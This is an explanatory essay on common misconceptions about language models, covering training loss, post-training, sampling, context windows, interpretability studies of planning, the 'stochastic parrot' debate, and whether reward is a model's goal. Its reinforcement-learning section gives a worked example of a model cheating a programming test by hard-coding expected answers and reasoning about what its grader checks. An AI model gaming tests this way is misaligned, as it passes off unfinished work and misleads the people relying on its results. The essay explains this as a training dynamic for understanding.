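# Recurring misconceptions about how language models work

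## How a language model is trained and run

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. Journalists, academics, judges, officials, AI researchers and other informed commentators often sum up these products by saying that the model only predicts the next word, that it copies stored text, or that it tries to maximize its reward.

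Formulas of this kind start from real features of language models, and the mistake is usually a conclusion that those features do not support. Some of these claims are deflationary, describing models as simpler or less capable than the evidence shows. Others are inflationary, attributing goals, self-knowledge or human traits to models without evidence. Separating the true part from the bad inference takes some knowledge of how a model works. It has a handful of parts, and understanding them takes very little mathematics.

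### Tokens, weights and pretraining

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Each token has an ID number, and the model takes in these numbers rather than the words themselves.

The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set these strengths are called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which programmers do not choose by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review for policymakers of the evidence on general-purpose AI, most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose attention mechanism gives some parts of the input more influence than others on each step of the calculation.

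Training begins with pretraining. Developers gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates and some harmful material, and have the model predict each token in the remaining text from the tokens before it. Nobody needs to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the token that actually comes next. In a chunk of five tokens, tokens one to four are the input and tokens two to five are the correct answers, so the chunk yields four predictions. The model makes all four in one pass, while a mask prevents each position from using the tokens that follow it.

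Scoring a prediction takes one line. The textbook author Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Feed the model the first three words, look up the probability p that it gave to "chocolate", and take the negative of the natural logarithm:

L = −log p

L is the loss for that token. The loss is 1.39 if p is 0.25 and 0.69 if p is 0.5. It is zero if p is 1 and 4.61 if p is 0.01, so it rises steeply when the model gave a very low probability to the token that came next. The training loss is the average over all the tokens. For a text with just two predictions, at 0.25 and 0.5, it is 1.04.

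After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that average, and the training program shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which gives high probability to the kinds of continuations that followed similar contexts in the training text.

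Raschka points out that the formula has no term for truth, helpfulness or obedience to instructions. If the next word in a training document makes the sentence false, that word still counts as the correct prediction. A base model can still learn a great deal of accurate information, because much of the text is accurate and knowing the subject helps the model predict it.

The average loss is also called log-perplexity, and its exponential is called perplexity. A loss of 1.04 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.8, which is the uncertainty of a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Prediction is also equivalent to compression. A good code can store a token of probability 0.5 in one bit and a token of probability 0.25 in two, so a better predictor produces a smaller file. For this reason, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), can describe pretraining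 as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

### Post-training

A base model continues documents. Given a question, it may well continue with another question, because questions often appear in lists. Developers use post-training to turn it into an assistant or an agent.

In one part of post-training, people write instructions together with good responses, and the model trains on these examples. The training uses the same next-token loss as in pretraining, except that developers often calculate it only on the response tokens.

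In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own outputs instead of a fixed text. Each output receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's ratings of answers, usually through a second model trained to predict those ratings. In mathematics and programming, a computer can score the outputs by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against tests. If a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct, training raises the probability of the tokens in those two attempts and lowers that of the tokens in the other six. The successful attempts don't have to resemble anything a person has written.

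All these methods change the weights set in pretraining, but the pretraining loss doesn't measure any of their effect. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops Claude, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) when he considers the loss as a measure of AI progress. He lists some of what the reinforcement learning stage teaches, including solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

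Specialists disagree about how much each stage of training contributes. Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that pretraining has already produced. With that argument, in November 2026, OpenAI released the loss of 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had held out of training. But in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) noticed that the loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concluded that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason at length. The loss has fallen faster since then. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and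 by about 0.156 a year afterwards. This means that the typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) was rising by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

These losses per token may not be directly comparable, because they depend on how the tokenizer splits the text, and OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The sample of code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend may be a measurement artifact. Still, Pachocki and Mowshowitz disagree less than they seem to, since a stage can be indispensable without being the source of the latest gains. Both views fit Raschka's account, in which pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the software around the model puts it to use.

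### How text comes out

When people use a model, its weights stay fixed and it runs in a loop. Raschka follows one round with the prompt "Every effort moves you". The model takes in the prompt and scores every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, say a comma, and adds it to the text. The next round starts from the prompt plus the comma. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds, each starting from all the text so far. The loop stops when the model produces a token that marks the end, when the text reaches a length limit, or when another rule in the application ends it.

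Picking the token is usually a matter of chance. In sampling, the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j).

A model with a vocabulary of only three tokens might give them scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, every score doubles before the exponential is taken, which raises the leading token's probability to about 87%.

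| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

Some rows add up to 101 because of rounding. Temperature changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so by convention many systems instead pick the top-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

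Other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. With that total at 80%, top-p keeps two tokens in the example at temperature 1, because the first has a probability of only 67% and the second brings the sum to 91%. At temperature 0.5, the first token reaches 80% on its own, so the draw is no longer random.

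None of this changes the weights. Raschka adds that such settings affect how varied the output is but cannot supply knowledge or reasoning ability, and that a high temperature can produce more errors as well as more alternatives. Not every user has access to these settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, written for programmers who reach models through that company's service, the model ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k value they send.

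### Context, reasoning and tools

The context window is the maximum length of text that a model can draw on in a given round. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Context windows* compares it to a working memory and distinguishes it from the body of text used in training. The window has to fit the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, any documents and images, descriptions of the available tools, the results those tools return, and the model's own output, including its reasoning. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic elsewhere compares to three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

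A chat seems continuous because the application sends the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message. The model can use a name the user mentioned ten messages ago because the name is in the input again. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the application has to shorten it, and the model can no longer use what was removed unless the application puts it back.

Many current models write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate it token by token, in the same loop that produces the answer. Each token joins the context, so later steps can build on earlier ones, and a longer chain also uses more computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives high up until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. Without a chain of thought,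 a model answered "a sugar cube" and then explained away the clues that didn't fit. A reasoning model went through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. This is only one example, and the report also warns that such chains can be irrelevant, unproductive or repetitive.

Models also use tools through text. The model writes a request for, say, a web search or a calculation in an agreed format. Software outside the model recognizes the request, carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model resumes generating text. If the software lets the model repeat this cycle many times, planning, acting and reacting to results, the model and software together are an agent.

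People use a deployed system, which consists of one or more models together with instructions, tools, stored data and filters that can block certain inputs or outputs. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other software. The parts around the model can make a large difference. Zhicheng Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, cites a test of factual questions, FreshQA, on which GPT-4's accuracy improved by 32.6 to 49.0% when the software first retrieved relevant material and put it in the prompt. The test compared GPT-4 with and without retrieval, so the gain did not come from a better model.

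### What counts as a misconception

Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, also offers a test for these misconceptions. The article sets out four distinctions, and Lin defines a misconception as a claim that erases one of them and so makes people likely to draw a wrong conclusion about the system under discussion. Vagueness alone does not meet this definition, and neither does a conclusion that is wrong for unrelated reasons. "The model predicts the next token" is a true description of the loop above, and it is harmless unless someone infers from it that a system cannot do a task it demonstrably does. The test applies to specialists as much as to laypeople, since Lin notes that researchers can hold a technical account and an informal one side by side. Lin also uses the four distinctions to audit scientific publishers' rules on AI.

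The training objective is distinct from the deployed system. The loss, the number that the training program lowers, does not describe everything a finished product can do after post-training, with tools and a million tokens of context. People who overlook this distinction may underestimate a system by inferring its limits from the loss formula, or overestimate it by supposing that it must want a low loss. Even a full description of the system can leave out how people work with it, which can also affect results. In a 2024 randomized trial that Lin discusses, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In a later trial using the same cases, the physician and the AI assessed each case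 independently before the AI combined their views. Accuracy reached 82 to 85%, against 75% with conventional resources, an improvement Lin attributes to the workflow.

A model's distribution is the full set of probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and a sample is the text that one series of draws produces. In the three-token example, the least likely token has a 9% chance at temperature 1, so it appears about once in eleven draws, and someone who tried the prompt twice would probably not see it. A single answer, whether disappointing or brilliant, is therefore weak evidence of what the model tends to produce. Cautious instructions and a low temperature narrow the range of outputs, and the resulting blandness is partly due to the product's settings.

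The term "memory" covers three different things. Parametric memory is the compressed and incomplete trace of the training data in the model's weights. Contextual memory is the text currently in the context window. External memory consists of the logs, user profiles and document collections that a product stores outside the model and may insert into a later prompt. For example, a user's birthday is in the context if the user just typed it, in external storage if the product saved it to a profile, and in the weights only if training put it there, so deleting it means something different in each case.

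Lin's remaining distinction, between competence and agency, is the most contentious. Competence is the ability to do tasks reliably. Agency covers beliefs, desires and intentions, words Lin would reserve for carefully specified functional roles. This rule about word use is sensible, since fluent first-person prose is poor evidence of stable aims. But Lin also states that language models lack human-like understanding, unified beliefs or intentions, and conscious experience, while granting them "functional understanding", the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. Lin is more guarded in the article's conclusion, conceding that the framework does not settle whether models genuinely understand.

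Others dispute Lin's denial or draw the line elsewhere. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, write that large language models appear to have some understanding of language, and do not limit the word there to a lesser, functional kind. A commentary in *Nature* went much further, declaring that artificial general intelligence had arrived by the standards people apply to one another. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, rejects that conclusion and attributes it to functionalism, the theory that something is a mental state because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. Much of the disagreement depends on whether one accepts that theory. A functionalist who agrees that a model uses information as a person who understands would has little reason to deny that it understands,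 whereas someone who thinks understanding requires a body or conscious experience will deny it however well the model performs. On either view, inferring agency from competence still requires further argument. Lin's denial is one position in an open dispute, so rejecting it is not in itself a misconception.

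## The claim that a model only predicts the next word

In *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*, published in The Atlantic in June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper argued that AI is a con and that language models do not and never will understand anything. He wrote that they "produce writing not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word is likely to follow another. Other writers quoted the sentence, including a blogger who grants in *AI and the Man Behind the Curtain* that such descriptions oversimplify but says they still capture the essential point.

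The journalist Kelsey Piper responded in 2026 with *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a column in The Argument. Piper installed GPT-2, an early and very small base model, and typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued with an invented story about a president who resigned under fire and entered Congress in 1887. When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter", it produced a passage about a Mrs. Taylor and some old documents. Claude responded to the same request with a rather poor poem that correctly named Rutherford B. Hayes. Piper concluded that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are not simply next-token predictors, because they also undergo instruction training and reinforcement learning, and called claims like Harper's "highbrow misinformation".

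The demonstration shows clearly that a base model continues documents rather than obeying requests. It is weaker evidence about where ability comes from, because GPT-2 differs from Claude in size and age as well as in post-training, and Piper admits that GPT-2 is a very weak predictor. A strong base model will often answer the same question if the prompt looks like a quiz with the answers filled in. Piper also takes a side in the dispute between Pachocki and Mowshowitz by crediting post-training with almost all of the intelligent behavior people observe.

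Some readers were not persuaded, and one commenter wrote, "All LLMs in all stages of production are next token predictors". On this view, fine-tuning and the company's hidden instructions both shift the probabilities, but nearly all the information was already in the base model.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that this claim confuses how a model was trained with how it works inside. Learning to predict words shaped the model, much as evolution shaped people, but it doesn't follow that the inside of the model consists of guesses about words. He also appeals to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience that the brain learns by predicting its next sensation. On this theory, children learn addition partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult doing a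 sum is not guessing at a teacher's words. The comparison with the brain is open to dispute, and Alexander himself calls it close but not exact, but his distinction between a model's training and its inner workings doesn't depend on it.

### Three meanings of the phrase

Piper and the commenter can both be right, because "next-token prediction" can mean the form of a model's output, the pretraining objective, or the computation inside the model. Harper's sentence switches from describing the output to describing the computation.

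As a description of the output, the phrase is true of Claude, ChatGPT and nearly every other chatbot, all of which write one token at a time. (There are also diffusion models, which don't write from left to right, but few chatbots use them.) This format does not restrict what kind of text can come out. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any text of n tokens is a product of next-token probabilities:

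p(x_1, ..., x_n) = p(x_1) × p(x_2 | x_1) × ... × p(x_n | x_1, ..., x_{n−1})

A person might finish the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" by first choosing a profession, "accountant" 70% of the time and "bookkeeper" 30%, and then adding the right article. A program that writes one token at a time can match these probabilities exactly by giving "an" a probability of 0.7 and "a" a probability of 0.3, then always writing "accountant" after "an" and "bookkeeper" after "a". But it can only get the article right if information about the profession affects that choice before the profession appears. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (Boris the Brave, 2026) compares this to driving. Every journey is a series of turns, but a driver who thought only about the next turn would navigate badly.

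The phrase "only predicts the next word" fits pretraining but leaves out much of the training that follows. In pretraining, a probability of 0.25 is a forecast that can be scored against the next word of an actual document. In reinforcement learning, there is no such document to check the probability against, only a score for the whole response. A probability of 0.25 is then just how often the software will pick that token at temperature 1. Boris the Brave therefore sees no meaningful sense in which a model trained this way is trying to predict a particular token. The commenter could reply that the model predicts what a good assistant would write, but any source of text, including a person, can be described this way, so we learn nothing about the source's limits from the description.

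Piper also makes a weaker argument, that chatbots must be doing more than producing the likeliest next token because they can write surprising, unpredictable sentences when asked. But surprising text is the likely continuation of a request for surprising text. The example does show that "likely" means likely given the context, which is very different from common.

Even pretraining does not limit a model to calculating what helps predict the next word. Attention lets later positions in a text use what the network calculated at earlier ones, so when the training program adjusts the weights to improve the prediction of token 50, it also adjusts the calculations at token 10 that fed into it. Training can thus favor calculations that don't help predict token 11 but help predict much later tokens. Pretraining also works against this kind of preparation, because the model always gets the real text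 so far. If it gives a low probability to "an" where the document has "an", the document supplies the word anyway, and the model never has to continue from its own bad choice.

The loss formula scores the probabilities the network outputs but doesn't specify how the network should compute them. Even people who know the training procedure well can overlook this. *A.I. Isn't People*, in the newsletter Today in Tabs, rejects the common statement that nobody really understands how language models work, on the grounds that the programmer Andrej Karpathy has written a complete one in 200 lines of code. Those lines specify the training procedure and the loop but not the weights, which determine what a trained model does with a question about tax law. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell distinguishes the training procedure from the computation a trained model performs. Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*,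 in The Yale Review, gives the standard account of training on the next word, while an interview in Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), presents Mitchell's view that AI is an "alien intelligence" whose workings researchers still lack good methods to measure.

The phrase has able defenders. The forum post *No, really, it predicts next tokens* sets fine-tuning aside and argues that training has optimized every part of a base model for this one task, so describing the model any other way only makes it harder to understand. Yet the same post allows that a powerful enough predictor could write workable designs for nanotechnology if the character it was imitating would write them, so even this defense doesn't imply a limit on what a model can do. A reader of Boris the Brave argues more modestly that the phrase helps explain why models are so uneven, with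 skills that depend heavily on the available training text. That is reasonable as a claim about the effects of pretraining.

None of this proves that models think. Alexander also writes that what prediction has built, in both people and AIs, looks like "good, normal thinking". That claim needs evidence from inside the network, and so does Harper's denial.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Rhyme is a good test of planning because the last word of a line must satisfy a constraint set many tokens earlier. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line compared the man's hunger to "a starving rabbit". It might have improvised until the last word and then found a rhyme, or chosen "rabbit" first and written toward it. The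 researchers expected improvisation and, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), had set out to show that the model did not plan.

The units of a neural network are hard to interpret because each does many unrelated jobs. The team trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million "features". A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as a word, a sound or a topic. The team traced backward from "rabbit" and found that important features were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the line.

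The feature's activity could have been a by-product, so the team changed it to see whether the line would change too. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model ended the line in "habit" and rephrased the middle to fit. When they added a feature for "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Making the same change at any other token had no effect on the ending. The team then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended in the injected word.

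The paper reports finding features for planned words in only about half the poems examined, and it is unclear whether the method missed the others or the model sometimes improvises. The tracing method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published examples were chosen from those successes. These limits would be a serious problem for a claim that models usually plan, but they matter much less here, because one well-tested exception is enough to refute the claim that models never look past the next word.

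### Where to break a line

The second Anthropic study examines how a model predicts line breaks, a task that is literally next-token prediction. Much of the text in training data, such as old emails, source code and court rulings, has lines of fixed width, and a line break is a token like any other. Predicting a line break requires the width of the lines, the number of characters already used in the current line, and the length of the next word. The model has to compute these from a list of token numbers, because it can't see the edge of the page as a person can.

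Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, stripped the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and wrapped the text again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places at every width. In one test passage, the current line had 42 characters and the limit was about 50. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten characters with its space and full stop, and the model predicted a line break.

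The researchers found that the network keeps a running count of the characters in the line. It stores the count as a position along a twisted curve in six dimensions, which keeps neighboring counts distinguishable without needing a separate dimension for each. It stores the line width on a similar curve. Certain attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, rotate one curve against the other so that they respond when the count is close to the width. Several heads do this at different distances from the edge, and their combined output estimates the space left. Late in the network, the model compares this estimate with a representation of the upcoming word, which determines whether a line break becomes likely.

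The researchers intervened here too, deleting the six dimensions that hold the count. This made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. Replacing the stored count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum". The count is approximate, with a typical error of about five characters when the researchers read it off early in the network.

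Alexander illustrates the point about levels well with this study. The network was trained to predict the next token and it output a next token, but in between it counted and compared. It also had to represent "aluminum" in order to output something else, so the word it was working with was not the next token. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on models with public weights, found that size alone does not determine which models place line breaks well.

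### How far ahead models plan

Both Anthropic studies examined one company's model, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. In 2026 several groups looked for planning in open models, with mixed results.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model to produce a certain later word and also shapes the words before it so that the later word fits. Being able to read a future word off the network is not enough, because output can be predictable without being planned, as with a program that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6.

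They tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on sentences like the one about financial records. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest got "an" right more than 80% of the time. In the models that could do the task, features for "accountant" were active before the article appeared. Switching these features off made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five where a model had failed made it much better. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which is more common and which the models produced by default.

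That is planning one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen found little planning across a whole line of verse. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for the original rhyme sound and strengthened those for a different one. The models with 8 and 14 billion weights then ended the second line on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest normally rhymes around 60% of the time. Next, they tested whether the earlier words in the second line had changed to lead up to the new ending. They removed the last word from both the altered line and the original, and had the model complete each while they kept pushing it toward the new rhyme. It reached that rhyme about equally often from either line, so the earlier words had changed, but not in a way that clearly led up to the new ending. These models mostly began a line without a plan and brought in the rhyme sound near the end, though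 a few features did seem to prepare a short phrase such as "in the night".

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more positive result from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. For each pair of rhyme sounds, the researchers averaged the network's activity over lines ending in each sound and added the difference at the end of a new line. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, a line that had ended "where true joy will sing" now ended "bathed in golden light", so the change affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. They also took second lines that the models had written normally, deleted the first line and the final word, and had the models supply that word again. In every model, the new word had the original rhyme sound more often than expected by chance. They conclude that implicit planning is universal, even in models with a billion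 weights.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence of planning. A line passes Maar and colleagues' test if it makes its own rhyme somewhat more likely than chance, but it may still suit a new rhyme no better than the old line did. It also matters where the intervention is made. All 23 models responded to a change at the last word of the first line, the word to be rhymed with. A change there is close to changing the prompt. It shows that the word influences the next line, but a model could produce that effect by referring back to the word whenever it needed a rhyme, without choosing an ending in advance.

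In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguished between these possibilities. They ran a model on two first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear". They then copied the model's internal state at one token from one run into the other and counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme.

| Model | State swapped at the rhyme word | State swapped at the line break |
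|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In larger models from all three families, a simple statistical method could detect the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Only Gemma 3 27B used that information, and five attention heads carried about 90% of the effect. Each figure in the table comes from five pairs of lines with 20 completions each, but the gap between 67% and 2% is too large for the small sample to explain.

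In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) first reported reproducing Anthropic's finding in two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, then corrected the paper in July. The intervention worked only at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word, where in one example it raised the probability of "around" from about one in twenty million to 46%. The same intervention at the line break had no effect, so the result is little evidence that the models plan the line in advance.

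Verse is also an unusually favorable case for finding planning. When Ma and Rui applied their statistical reader to ordinary text, its accuracy fell with every step ahead, and at eight tokens it did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the couplets, it did far better at predicting the rhyme word, which came eight tokens after the line break on average. Models seem to look further ahead when the task demands it. But the test on ordinary text looked for exact words, so it could have missed a general plan for the paragraph. None of these studies covers a current flagship model, and a model that reasons in text can write its plan in the chain of thought.

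The claim that a model only predicts the next word is false as a description of its computation. But it would be an overstatement to say that the small models whose internals researchers have been able to study generally plan what they will say.

### Meaning and stochastic parrots

The linguist Emily Bender has a better argument than Harper's for denying that language models understand. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Alexander Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what people intend to communicate with them. What people intend to communicate is usually about something outside language. Text gives a learner only the forms, so they argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn the relation, however much text it gets.

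"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates its argument with a thought experiment in which two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and then cuts in and impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk well. But when the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice, because it has never come across bears or sticks.

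The octopus story now looks wrong as a prediction of what text-trained systems would be unable to do, since current models give usable advice about many things they know only from text. Bender and Koller could answer that the models have read what people wrote about bears and the octopus had not. Their central claim is about what meaning is, so good advice cannot refute it. However, their premise that models train on form alone holds less well now. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its training data tied forms to something beyond them. Many models now train on images as well as text, and reinforcement learning on programming tasks checks what a program does when it runs.

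The experiments bear on this argument only indirectly. Hanna and Ameisen note that a planning feature for a word appears to represent just that word, in any context, and a representation of the word "rabbit" need not be connected to rabbits. The findings of Lindsey and colleagues go a little further. When they asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the shared part of the mechanism were active in all three languages, so these features are not tied to the word forms of one language. A functionalist may see this as the beginnings of a concept. Bender can reply that text alone is enough to learn which words correspond across languages. Measuring features will not settle which of them is using "meaning" correctly.

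The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. The paper describes a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together linguistic forms from its training data, according to how they tend to combine and without reference to meaning. The part about meaning repeats the 2020 argument. "Haphazardly" is an empirical claim, and it doesn't fit a network that keeps a character count or picks a rhyme and then writes toward it. Piper points out that the phrase dates from when post-training was at an early stage.

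"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) is mostly about the energy and money that large models consume and who bears the burden, web text that overrepresents dominant views, datasets too big for anyone to document, and readers who assume that fluent text must have a mind behind it. These concerns would be just as serious if every model planned ahead as it wrote. People who quote the phrase "stochastic parrots" to dismiss either AI or the paper tend to overlook them.

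Bender's recent work depends even less on the inner workings of models. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not name a coherent set of technologies and has served as marketing since researchers coined it for a grant proposal in the 1950s. Bender classes language models among machines that generate synthetic media, and holds that grouping them with protein folding, chess programs and face matching creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. Experiments cannot decide how people should use a label. But Bender also states as fact that these are all separate, purpose-built systems, which is only partly true of language models. Software that predicts protein shapes is a different system from a chatbot. However, Bender also lists translation as a separate technology, and a chatbot's model translates with the same weights it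 uses to write code and rhyming couplets.

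## The claim that the training loss or reward is the model's goal

Two inflationary claims about language models' goals are based on the formula used in training, without any evidence about the trained model. One is that a language model's goal is to predict the next token, and the other is that a model trained by reinforcement learning wants reward. These claims can seem obvious because developers train models to predict text and then to earn high scores.

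The forum post *No, really, it predicts next tokens* comes close to the first version when it argues that training has optimized every part of a base model for prediction. That may be true, but natural selection optimized every part of the heart for pumping blood, and hearts don't want anything. A low loss would also be an odd goal for a system that writes. A model with that goal would have a reason to produce very predictable text, such as the same word over and over. At temperature 1, a base model instead writes text roughly as unpredictable as its training documents. Nobody calculates a loss when people use the finished model, either.

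The claim about reward has more support in authoritative sources. A standard textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". According to a well-known survey, the agent's job is to find a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that "maximizes some long-run measure of reinforcement". In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) cites both statements as examples of a widespread mistake in the field. Turner had believed the claim even after writing a doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning.

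*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the "reward hypothesis" among the field's dogmas. This hypothesis holds that any goal or purpose can be described as maximizing some reward. Even if this is true, it doesn't follow that a system trained on a particular reward function will acquire the matching goal.

The textbook definitions correctly describe the problem the learning algorithm is meant to solve. Developers choose a reward, and the algorithm looks for weights that score well. The trained model consists of the weights the algorithm has found so far. Whether this model pursues anything, and if so what, is a separate question.

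### One reinforcement learning step

In each step, the model receives a prompt x and writes an output y, including any chain of thought. A separate program, the grader, then calculates a score R. Finally, the training program changes the weights, written θ:

θ_new = θ + η × R × ∇ log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability the model gave the whole output y, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ log p(y | x) is a list with one entry for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which the log-probability of y would rise if that weight increased. A positive score therefore makes the same output more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and a score of zero changes nothing. Averaged over many outputs, these steps raise the expected score, and in this sense the algorithm maximizes reward.

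Suppose a model has a single weight w and two ways to pass a programming test. It can repair the program, or it can cheat by hard-coding the answers that the test expects. It cheats with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−w), which is currently 25%. If it happens to cheat, the gradient of log p is 1 − p, or 0.75. With a learning rate of 1 and a score of 1, w rises by 0.75, from −1.10 to −0.35, and the probability of cheating rises to 41%. If the grader had caught the cheat and given a score of −1, the probability would have fallen to 14%. (Real learning rates are far smaller.)

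R appears in this calculation only as a multiplier, which the training program applies after the model has finished writing. The model never receives R as an input, and the formula doesn't require the model to represent R, let alone prefer a high value.

But the formula doesn't prevent a model from learning to reason about its grader. The gradient passes through whatever computation produced the output, and a positive score strengthens that computation. If the model hard-coded the answers out of habit, training strengthens the habit. If it first wrote in its chain of thought that the grader would check only three cases, that sentence is part of the output y, and training makes such sentences more likely too.

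Developers usually score an output relative to other attempts at the same prompt. One common method, GRPO, computes an output's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the output's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the weights do not change. A perfect score can therefore have no effect on the model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward is a treat the model receives.

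Turner's essay deals with methods of this family. Some other reinforcement learning systems estimate future reward while they act, in order to plan, and the textbook language is closer to literally true of them.

### Evolution as a counterexample

Training that selects for X does not necessarily produce a model that pursues X. Turner uses the well-known counterexample of evolution, which selected organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on. Yet spreading their genes is not people's main goal. They want food, sex, friends and status, and they use contraception.

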